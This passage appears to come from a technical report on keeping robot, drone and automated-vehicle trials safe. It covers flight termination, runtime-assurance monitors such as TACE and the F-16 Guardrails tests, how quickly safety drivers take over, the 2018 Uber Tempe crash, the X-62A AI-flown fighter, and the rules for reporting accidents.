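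The drawback is unwanted stops. Suppose that one message in ten goes missing at random. If the relay opens after three missing messages in a row, the vehicle stops unnecessarily about every two minutes. If the relay opens only after six, the vehicle does so about once every 30 hours, but at 20 kilometres per hour it travels 3.3 metres before the relay opens, instead of 1.7. In practice, messages often go missing in bursts, for example when the vehicle passes behind an earth bank, so waiting longer helps less than in this example. The Army suggests using software to predict where on the course the signal to the vehicle or its emergency stop will be weak. The team can then move the observer or the route.

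Standing still is a good final state for most ground robots. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that it also suits groups of robots, because the distances between them no longer change once they have all stopped. But robots with different steering and drive systems cannot all stop in the same way. A tall vehicle that brakes hard in a bend may roll over, and any vehicle that stops on a railway crossing is still in danger.

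### Ways to end a flight

Neither a fixed-wing aircraft nor a multirotor can wait in the air for long while engineers work out what is wrong. A fixed-wing aircraft needs airspeed to stay up. A multirotor can hover, but hovering drains the battery and depends on the same motors, sensors and software that may have caused the problem.

| Response | What must still work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
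| Return home | Navigation, flight controls, motors and enough battery | The route may cross people, obstacles or other traffic |
| Land immediately | Flight controls, motors and height measurement | The ground below may be a road, a lake or a crowd |
| Parachute | The release mechanism, with enough height for the canopy to open | Wind may carry the aircraft out of the cleared area |
| Engine cut | The cut-off device | A multirotor falls, and a fixed-wing aircraft may glide for kilometres |
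| Destruction | The destruct device | The aircraft is lost, and debris or fire may cause further harm |

Returning home does the least damage but requires almost every part of the aircraft to be working. Cutting the engine or destroying the aircraft requires very few working parts, so testers keep those responses for an aircraft they can no longer control. A team may also combine responses, for example by stopping the propellers before releasing a parachute so that the lines do not get caught in them.

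### What a flight termination system must prove

Flight termination systems on American ranges typically used a destructive mechanism that left the aircraft without lift or thrust, according to the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operation* (2008).

Under the Range Commanders Council's 2018 criteria, a drone needs safeguards of this kind if its hazard analysis calls for them, or if the flight would otherwise fail the criteria on casualties, property damage or collisions. The range may ask for one or more of the following:

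- verification that the termination system meets the council's separate flight termination standard;
- proof that the equipment meets an established reliability standard for its type;
- evidence that the team has tested it and can monitor it in flight or check it before take-off.

A software safeguard, such as a "fly home" routine, needs its own hazard analysis under an approved software safety programme. The range also has to check that its termination transmitters are adequate.

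A test range can choose among these options, but high reliability is hard to prove by testing alone. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a device works at least 999 times in 1,000, a team would have to trigger it about 3,000 times without a failure. If the device severs a cable with an explosive cutter, each trial uses up a cutter. Engineers therefore also rely on tests of individual parts and on duplicate components.

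The radio link can be less reliable than the device it triggers. Conventional termination transmitters need a line of sight to the aircraft, so the council looked for a way to reach drones beyond the horizon. After analysing more than 60 systems on the ground and in space, it chose the Iridium satellite network and built a prototype. Engineers in California used the prototype to send commands to a drone flying over Maryland.

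In about 104 hours of link tests, the receiver could accept commands 96.61 per cent of the time, while the flight termination standard required 99.9 per cent. That is about two minutes without a link in every hour, compared with less than four seconds under the standard. The receiver was disconnected for 3.5 hours, but the ground station registered only about 1.2 hours, so for more than two hours a safety officer would have thought the link was working when it was not. Commands also took up to 4 seconds to arrive when the network was busy, and an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second travels 200 metres in that time. These figures are old, and the operators expected new software to reduce the disconnections, but they are still a good reason to measure a termination link from the aircraft's end.

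An aircraft cannot simply copy the utility vehicle's stop, because the results show that the network's ordinary faults would soon have destroyed a healthy aircraft if every interruption had ended the flight. But an aircraft that ends its flight only on command will fly on if it loses the link. A designer can compromise by ending the flight only after the signal has been missing for a set time, and the cleared area must then cover the distance the aircraft could fly in that time.

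Interference or an unauthorised user could also trigger a termination system. The satellite prototype guarded against this with encryption and a check that each command was genuine. If, to use invented figures, an aircraft goes out of control once in 1,000 flights and its termination system triggers falsely once in 500, the system brings down two working aircraft for every one that needs terminating. This costs only money over cleared ground, but over people the false triggers add to the crash rate, and the flight may be safer without the system.

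For aircraft with a good flight record, the council considered commands milder than termination. A safety officer could send the aircraft back to base, have it circle a fixed point while engineers look for the fault, or restart its flight computer. None of these works if the aircraft has stopped responding, so anyone who removes the termination system is relying on the good record to continue.

### When the link drops

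A lost-link routine is what a robot is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator. A ground robot can usually stop, but a drone may circle for a few seconds in case the link returns, climb to improve reception, fly home and land. Each step makes sense on its own, but together they can conflict with other safeguards.

A robot's safety routines can each pass their own tests and still conflict with one another. Suppose a drone loses its link at a height of 40 metres, under a geofence with a limit of 50. Its lost-link routine is to climb to 60 metres before flying home. At 50 metres the geofence takes over, and if its response is also to return home, the drone starts the same climb again. It may stay at the limit until its battery runs low and a third routine makes it land wherever it is. The team can avoid this by setting the return height below the limit and deciding in advance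 which routine has priority. It should then test the routines together, first in simulation and then by cutting the link near the boundary.

A drone that has lost its link is also a problem for other aircraft, because its pilot can no longer steer it away from them. Air traffic controllers need to know beforehand where the drone will go, at what height, and how long after losing the link it will head there. The Range Commanders Council wants procedures for a lost link and for a drone that keeps flying under power without responding to commands.

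One fault can also affect several drones at once. If three drones share a ground station and a home point, a power cut at the station sends all three to the same place. Testers can give each drone its own return height and landing spot with almost no effort.

### How runtime assurance works

An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger. Runtime assurance instead uses a simple monitor, which checks a complex controller and takes over before the robot breaks a safety limit. The classic design is called Simplex.

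1. An untrusted controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes a command. Nobody has to prove that its commands are always safe.
2. The monitor measures the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. The monitor checks whether that state is in the safe set, which contains every state from which the backup controller can still keep the robot within its limits.
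4. If it is, a switch passes the command to the motors. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup controller.
5. The backup controller carries out a simple action that engineers have checked thoroughly, such as braking in a straight line.
6. Once the robot is well inside the safe set again, the switch may return control to the untrusted controller.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the backup does not need to match the main controller's abilities. A backup that can only brake cannot deliver supplies, but it is much easier for engineers to verify than a neural network.

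The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour towards a wall one metre away has not hit anything, but no backup controller can prevent the crash.

Take a vehicle driving straight at a wall. Its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second, and the backup controller applies them fully. The monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, so the total delay is up to 0.4 seconds. The team also allows 1 metre for position error. The monitor switches to the backup when:

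distance to wall ≤ 1 + 0.4 × speed + speed² / (2 × 3)

| Speed | Distance at which the backup takes over |
|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 3.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 7.2 m |
| 10 m/s | 21.7 m |

The calculation is the same as for a geofence set-back, but the monitor repeats it at every check using the vehicle's current speed, so a slower vehicle can get closer to the wall.

This rule wrongly assumes that the vehicle's speed stays constant during the delay. If the untrusted controller is accelerating the vehicle by 2 metres per second every second, the speed rises from 5 to 5.8 metres per second before the brakes respond. The backup then has to take over 8.8 metres from the wall, not 7.2. A sound monitor therefore assumes the worst command that the controller could give. It also relies on the brakes slowing the vehicle at the expected rate. If mud reduces that rate from 3 to 2 metres per second every second,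 a vehicle that switches at 8.8 metres hits the wall at about 2.7 metres per second, even if its position reading is perfect.

Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software follows a rule, does not remove this kind of error. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) verified a monitor for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The monitor orders a stop when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. But a robot moving at half a metre per second covers that distance in a tenth of a second, so it could hit the obstacle even though the monitor gave the right order. Their method covers only safety rules of this kind, not sensor processing or the safety of the whole system. They tested it in simulation and in a laboratory.

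### TACE, an early watchdog for test drones

*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes TACE, a system that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed for test ranges. Its monitor, the Watchdog, runs on board the drone. Test staff decide beforehand where the drone may fly, how close it may come to other vehicles and how steeply it may bank. If the drone breaks one of these limits, the Watchdog sends the autopilot a command the test manager chose in advance, such as to circle.

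The range safety officer can add no-go areas during a flight, but the Watchdog can act without a link to the ground. When there is a link, safety messages go ahead of all other traffic, so an emergency stop command waits for at most one other message. TACE also feeds simulated aircraft into the drone's software, so the drone can react to an opponent with no risk of hitting it, while the Watchdog keeps the drone away from real vehicles.

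The developers flew TACE on small drones at Aberdeen and set up situations meant to make the drones break their limits. Scheidt and colleagues report that the Watchdog could prevent unsafe actions, but their phrase "guaranteed safe testing" overstates the result. They do not say how many violations the drones attempted, so their results give no failure rate. The Watchdog works through the autopilot, so it cannot stop a drone whose autopilot has failed. It responds once a limit has been broken, so testers have to set the limits some way inside the real boundary.

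The U.S. Air Force later adopted the system. A test unit at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew TACE in February 2019 in its first autonomy flight test (Thuloweit, 2019, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*). TACE sat between the computer making the decisions and the autopilot. According to Edwards AFB, the tests were part of Skyborg, a programme to develop autonomous capabilities for aircraft. APL, the Johns Hopkins laboratory, says TACE will also provide the watchdog for test aircraft in the Air Force's Autonomy Prime programme.

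### Results published in 2026

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested runtime assurance on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, does not switch abruptly to the backup. It blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ (lambda) depends on how far the aircraft is inside the safe set. The computer finds this margin by simulating the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state and taking the smallest margin to any limit along the way. Then λ = e^(−β × margin), where the engineers choose β (beta). With β = 0.5, a margin of 10 gives λ = 0.007, so the pilot has almost full control. A margin of 2 gives λ = 0.37, and at the edge of the safe set λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

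A human pilot on board acted as the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position. Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights. In one test with a limit of 4 g (four times normal gravity), the pilot demanded far more. The measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds slightly later than the computer commands. Singletary and colleagues count this as a success, which is reasonable if the pilot and airframe can tolerate the excess. If a wing would fail at 4 g, the software limit would have to be lower.

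These flights are strong evidence that the method can work on a fast, full-size aircraft, but weaker evidence that it can work with AI pilots, which may make mistakes that a test pilot would not think of trying. The calculations also treat the aircraft as a single point and ignore wind. In earlier outdoor flights, the same approach stopped a small quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour before it crossed a geofence.

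*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes trials of two safety filters on a ground delivery robot. A safety filter changes a command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe. The filters were trained on synthetic warehouse data and checked commands 200 times a second, while the robot's planner ran 20 times a second. With each filter, the robot completed ten random layouts of stationary obstacles without a collision. The calculated safety value sometimes fell slightly below zero, which means the robot had left its safe set, but an extra margin around the obstacles prevented contact. Ten runs without a collision are too few to rule out a collision rate as high as one in four.

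A monitor can act precisely when it has the exact location of a hazard. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter on a remotely operated humanoid that pulls the tool back when it comes within 50 millimetres of a switch it must not touch. The first automatic retreats began at measured gaps of 49.04 to 49.97 millimetres. The filter relies on a stored model of the scene, and nobody has an equally accurate model of every branch, ditch and walker outdoors.

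### Where is the safety boundary?

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test. The wrapper can work with any algorithm that fits its interface, including one whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Testers can therefore try more aggressive manoeuvres, recover the vehicle when something goes wrong and start again. Several programmes can also share one runtime assurance system, and a team that changes its software every week can keep the same monitor and backup.

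The department also lists drawbacks: a more complex design, a heavier computing load and more software to verify. It says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is "a significant challenge". These problems weaken its claim that runtime assurance lets testers explore complex behaviour "without the risk of catastrophic failures". Even a monitor that works perfectly can allow a crash if the boundary is wrong.

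In the wall example, the boundary depends only on distance and speed. A real vehicle's boundary also depends on slope, grip, load and steering angle. With 20 possible values for each of these six quantities, there are 64 million combinations, even without a moving person. Singletary and colleagues avoid mapping the whole boundary by simulating the backup manoeuvre only from the aircraft's current state. This method makes the calculation manageable but needs a good model of the aircraft, which the team may not have early in a test programme. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) points out that test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres partly to find out how an aircraft behaves. It proposes an alert, based on statistics from many simulated flights, that warns the pilot but does not take over. Errors in the simulator can still make the alert wrong.

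A very cautious boundary can keep a robot from finishing its task. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods in a narrow hallway, where a robot can hide in a side pocket while a moving obstacle passes. All three kept the robot safe, but two sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and it never reached its goal. The third let the main controller act on 87.5 per cent of steps, compared with 55.3 and 28.8 per cent for the others, and the robot finished the task. With constant interventions in a field trial, the team would also learn more about the backup than about the software it wanted to test.

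The Department of Defense suggests that monitors may use machine learning to detect anomalies. A learned detector might detect a fault that nobody had listed, but it is hard to verify, and the reason to trust a monitor is that it is simple. It would be safer to let the learned detector request a stop but never override a simple distance check.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail together with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera images or map. A geofence that shares the autopilot's satellite receiver has the same weakness. The paper recommends reporting which sensors a filter depends on, its longest delay, how often it raises false alarms and how often the robot recovers.

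## What can a safety pilot or safety driver do in time?

A safety operator can prevent an accident only if a fault becomes visible early enough and the operator is looking. In experiments, drivers took almost three seconds on average to take over an automated car after an alarm. Without an alarm, many did not react in time.

### Forms of the job

| Safety operator | How the person follows the robot | What can prevent a rescue |
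|---|---|---|
| Pilot aboard a test aircraft | Instruments, the view outside and the feel of the motion | A violent manoeuvre can make the pilot black out |
| Pilot on the ground with a transmitter | By eye, sometimes from 100 metres or more | From far away it is hard to tell which way a drone is facing |
| Driver in the seat | Through the windows, with hands and feet near the controls | Boredom, or a distraction such as a phone |
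| Follower on foot or in a chase vehicle | By eye, from behind or alongside | The robot may hide what is in front of it |
| Remote supervisor of several robots | Video and status data | The supervisor may be busy with another robot |

A person accompanying a ground robot usually only has to press the emergency stop, but a safety pilot has to keep flying after taking over. A pilot aboard the aircraft can best sense what it is doing, but is also exposed to the effects of its manoeuvres. Singletary and colleagues note that high g-forces can make fighter pilots disoriented or unconscious, which is one reason jets are fitted with automatic systems that pull them away from the ground.

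A laboratory can also restrict the flight so that less depends on the pilot. For example, a tether can hold a drone even if the pilot reacts too late. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (Bartlett, 2019) describes work on a wheeled drone at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The safety rules cover pilot training and have separate procedures for a fixed tether, a moving tether, untethered flight and autonomous flight. They allow untethered operation only indoors.

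*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes a German university project that used safety drivers in one of five stages. People first drove the vehicles manually, at no more than about 5 kilometres per hour. Automated driving began in the third stage, in a controlled environment with a safety driver as the fallback. In May 2023 the team demonstrated the vehicles without drivers on a test track. A committee had to approve each stage, using documented evidence about the remaining risk.

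### How long does a takeover take?

A safety pilot or driver has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the machine has to respond. If a car drifts towards a parked van, for example, the driver must work out whether the software is about to correct the drift. This takes time because robots often do odd things that turn out to be harmless, and it may be even harder to predict what a robot run by a foundation model will do next.

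The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds for 520 cases in the literature, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers may have been better trained, or the companies may have started timing at a different point.

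Measured takeover time also depends on when timing stops. Across the 540 takeovers in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car, so timing only to the button press would have left out more than half of the takeover.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and its driver takes 2.7 seconds, close to the review's average. The table divides that time between stages using invented figures.

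| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.0 s | 20 m |
| Understand | 0.8 s | 16 m |
| Decide | 0.4 s | 8 m |
| Act | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Brakes respond | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Car brakes at 9 m/s² | 2.2 s | 22 m |
| Total | 5.2 s | 82 m |

The total falls to 51 metres with the manufacturers' average reaction time of 1.14 seconds, and rises to 168 metres if the driver needs seven seconds. Drone pilots may react faster or slower than drivers, but the same calculation applies. EASA's sample calculation for a drone's safety margin allows the pilot one second to react. At 15 metres per second, a pilot who took 2.7 seconds would need about 25 metres more.

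Many of these studies start timing the response at an alarm, but in a silent failure there is no alarm, or it comes too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars and found that their warnings came only about half a second before the cars left their lanes.

Results for silent failures are much worse. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a closed-track study in which 38 per cent of drivers did nothing when the car drifted into the next lane. More than 30 per cent failed to avoid a stationary object, although they knew the system's limits, had their eyes on the road and kept their hands on the wheel. In another study, 75 per cent could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*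 (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) found that how long drivers took to correct a steering failure depended on how severe the failure was and how much else they had to think about. The paper's model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

Displaying the robot's plan may help. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites research in which drivers responded better to silent failures when the car projected its planned path onto the windscreen. If the path runs straight through a pedestrian, the driver can see the mistake before the car should have started to brake.

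### Why attention falls

People who monitor a system that rarely fails stop expecting it to fail, which psychologists call automation complacency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of this complacency from air traffic control, aircraft crashes, a ship's grounding and simulated industrial monitoring. It also cites research showing that people detect failures less reliably when a system rarely fails.

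Banning phones does not solve the whole problem. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that minds also wander when driving is monotonous, and that people struggle to stay vigilant even for short periods when supervising automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people in a driving simulator responded to hazards later when the car steered itself than when they drove.

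This can cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot makes one dangerous mistake an hour and its operator misses 1 in 100. One mistake gets through every 100 hours. If engineers cut the mistakes to one every 100 hours but the operator gets bored and misses 1 in 5, one gets through every 500 hours. The trial is then only five times as safe, even though the robot makes 100 times fewer mistakes.

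Experiments may overestimate how well people supervise over long periods. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the simulated car headed for a motorcycle in every automated drive. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position so that participants could not learn where to look, but they could still learn to expect a failure. A safety driver may go weeks without seeing one. However, safety drivers usually have more training than the volunteers in such studies.

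### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 72 kilometres per hour with one operator in the driver's seat. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

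| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
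| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency response | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber also had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators often encountered them.

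Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow gradually and sound an alarm. In this case, the alarm left the operator a fifth of a second before impact.

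The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off, as they always were when Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test with a dummy, the standard car could also avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

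The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve could have stopped in time.

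That limit seems a little strict, because a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. From 44 miles per hour (71 kilometres per hour), the Volvo needed about 21 metres to stop, which left 53 metres, or 2.7 seconds, before the driver had to brake. This is about the average takeover time in the literature, so even an attentive driver might have had almost no margin. A driver who began braking after three seconds would still have hit the pedestrian at about 38 kilometres per hour instead of 63, unless the pedestrian had already walked clear.

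The operator had completed three weeks of training, including practice with pedestrian dummies, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one to run more cars. Supervisors rarely checked the camera recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Occasional checks over the previous year had still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, which suggests regular checks would have caught more.

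The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber suspended its road tests and, when it resumed them in December 2018, put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also limited the cars to 40 kilometres per hour, which would cut the 82 metres in the earlier example to about 40. Unlike a second operator, the lower speed and automatic braking do not depend on anyone paying attention.

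The NTSB also recommended that the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated vehicles. NHTSA (2020) responded in March 2020. Rules for safety drivers still vary from place to place, and California's are stricter than Britain's. Voluntary standards include J3018, guidance on road testing of prototypes that the engineering body SAE International revised in 2020, and PAS 1884, a guide to safety operators that the British Standards Institution published in 2021.

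### An AI-controlled fighter

The U.S. Air Force's X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that AI software can fly while safety pilots sit in the cockpit. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023, according to Defense News (2024), and the pilots never had to take over.

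In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A started with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones and then nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their combined speed. At that speed they would cover 610 metres in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have had to decide before then whether they were about to collide.

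Much of the protection was automatic. The Air Current describes "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, they disconnect the AI, steady the aircraft and hand control to the safety pilot. The Test Pilot School had used this system long before the AI arrived and left it unchanged. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety analysis of a planned flight test, follows the same principle. The team tries every scenario in simulation first, the automatic protection leaves enough space for a recovery, and the safety pilot takes over if the other protections fail.

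The stable safety system also let engineers change the AI quickly. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, a team could update the AI with flight data and fly it again within hours. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the AI broke none of the training rules, which set safety and ethical norms for the flights. But none of these accounts gives the number of times the safety system tripped automatically, so the lack of pilot takeovers does not show how often the AI came close to a limit.

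The pilots also noticed problems that did not require a takeover. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule linking its closing speed to its distance from the target, and the engineers built the rule into its training. An automatic limit can stop an aircraft from getting too close, but it takes an experienced pilot to recognize a bad approach within the limits.

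Later programmes have kept pilots on board. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the X-62A's AI completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, using live infrared data. A parallel programme tested rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. The pilot can flip a switch to choose between human and AI control.

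### When is a human supervisor enough?

A person can make a trial safe only if, among other conditions, the time between the first visible sign of a fault and the harm is longer than the time needed to take over and stop. Someone walking behind a field robot that moves at 1 metre per second can usually stop it in time, because the robot travels less than 3 metres in 2.7 seconds, but a driver in fast city traffic often cannot.

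- The supervisor has no other task that requires looking away, and somebody regularly checks that he or she is watching.
- The stop or manual control still works when the robot's main computers have failed.
- Taking over leads to a safe state, and the supervisor has practised it recently.
- The supervisor can end a run without being blamed for spoiling it. This is harder if managers want a low number of interventions to publish.

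More robots per person make the first condition much harder to meet. Suppose a supervisor watches five vehicles on separate screens, looking at each for three seconds in turn. A vehicle that fails just after the supervisor looks away goes unwatched for 12 seconds. At 20 kilometres per hour, it travels 67 metres in that time, before the takeover begins. With ten vehicles, the wait rises to 27 seconds and the distance to 150 metres. If one robot needs a minute of help, nobody watches the others for that minute.

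If each of five robots fails once in 100 hours, their supervisor sees one failure every 20 hours on average. That is more often than with one robot, but may still be too rare to prevent boredom. A faulty software update or a lost radio link could also affect all five at once, and one person can deal with only one or two.

DARPA wants pilots eventually to direct teams of uncrewed aircraft. Each aircraft in such a team must avoid collisions and reach a safe state without help, so that the supervisor can set goals and solve problems that are not urgent. Testers can measure how many robots one person can handle by adding robots one at a time and triggering harmless faults without warning. If the person's slowest response takes longer than the robots can safely wait, the team needs fewer robots per person or slower robots.

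## What must be reported when a trial goes wrong?

The duty to report an accident in a robot trial depends mainly on who runs the trial, where it takes place and whether the robot flies. Suppose a test robot hits a passer-by, who breaks an arm, spends a night in hospital and misses two weeks of work. A US military team, a drone pilot or a company testing a car on a public road would have to report it. A company testing a ground robot in a private field in the US might not have to tell any regulator.

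| Trial | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military robot | Injury or damage that meets a mishap class | Each service sets its own | The service's safety centre | Statistics and some accident reports |
| US small civil drone | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to other property | 10 days | FAA | Rarely the individual report |
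| US civil drone of any size | Death, serious injury, or substantial damage to a certified drone | Immediately | NTSB | Findings, if it investigates |
| Automated vehicle on a US public road | Death, hospital treatment, a collision with a pedestrian, and similar | 5 days | NHTSA | Crash data, minus some details |
| The same, in a lesser crash | More than $1,000 of property damage | 15th of the next month | NHTSA | Crash data, minus some details |
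| Automated vehicle in California | Crashes in the state that the company reports to NHTSA | 10 days under the old rule; now tied to the federal reports | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Collision reports, at least under the old rule |
| EU or UK drone that needs no certificate or declaration | Death, serious injury, or involvement of a crewed aircraft | Investigators at once; aviation authority within 72 hours | Both | Investigators' reports |
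| Ground robot on private US land | An employee's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 for the rest | OSHA, the federal workplace regulator | Data on severe injuries |
| Ground robot on private British land | Listed injuries to workers, or a trip to hospital for treatment by anyone else | At once, with a full report within 10 days | Health and Safety Executive or local council | Mostly statistics |

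### On a military range

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) sorts mishaps into four classes by their worst outcome. The department raised the dollar thresholds for these classes in October 2019. *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, a 2026 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, still gives the Class A threshold as $2.5 million.

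| Class | Injury | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death or permanent total disability | $2.5 million or more |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital | $600,000 to $2.5 million |
| C | At least one day off work after the day of the injury | $60,000 to $600,000 |
| D | A lesser injury that still needs more than first aid | $25,000 to $60,000 |

If a robot breaks someone's arm, the event is a Class C mishap even if the robot is undamaged. If a $20,000 robot runs out of control and wrecks only itself, the event falls below every class.

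Large drones are harder to classify because the 2011 instruction is inconsistent. The destruction of a crewed aircraft is always Class A. The instruction's flowchart exempts drones under 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) from that rule, while its glossary exempts all drones. A test team that loses a one-tonne drone worth $2 million could therefore classify the loss as Class A or Class B.

The department also exempts "intentional or expected damage" to its own property during authorised testing. This is sensible because testers sometimes crash things on purpose, but a team that had listed a runaway in its hazard analysis could argue that it expected the damage. A test card that states the planned damage in advance weakens this argument. The department also exempts contractor mishaps if its staff were not directly supervising the contractor's employee, but it still investigates if its own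 people or property are harmed.

After a serious mishap, the military may hold two investigations. One, the safety investigation, exists only to prevent a recurrence. Investigators can promise confidentiality to witnesses who might otherwise hold back. The military may not use these witnesses' statements, or the investigators' conclusions, to discipline anyone or settle a claim for damages, and it does not release them under freedom-of-information law.

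The legal investigation collects evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public disclosure. The Air Force calls its version an accident investigation board. It has its own investigators, but the safety investigators share physical evidence and facts with them. It is required for most Class A mishaps, and for lesser ones if a lawsuit or strong public interest is likely. The passer-by may well sue over the broken arm, so the accident would probably lead to both a safety investigation and a legal one.

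For Class A and B mishaps that involve the design or use of a system, the office responsible for the robot must also analyse which hazards contributed. Engineers can then compare the original hazard analysis with what happened. The department does not require this analysis for Class C mishaps, so engineers might never make that comparison for the broken arm.

### Drones

If a civil drone flown under the ordinary American rules breaks a passer-by's arm, the pilot has 10 calendar days to report it to the FAA. The FAA's *Safety event reporting* rule also requires a report if damage to other people's property exceeds $500, but damage to the drone doesn't count. The NTSB treats most broken bones as serious injuries and requires immediate notice, so a pilot who knows only the FAA's deadline may notify the NTSB too late.

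The NTSB's *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022) replaced a weight threshold with a requirement that the drone have an airworthiness certificate. Previously, substantial damage to a drone of 300 pounds or more counted as an accident even if nobody was hurt. Now, if nobody is hurt, the destruction of a heavy prototype without any airworthiness approval doesn't meet the definition. The change suits small certified delivery drones, but it leaves out some of the experimental aircraft that regulators know least about.

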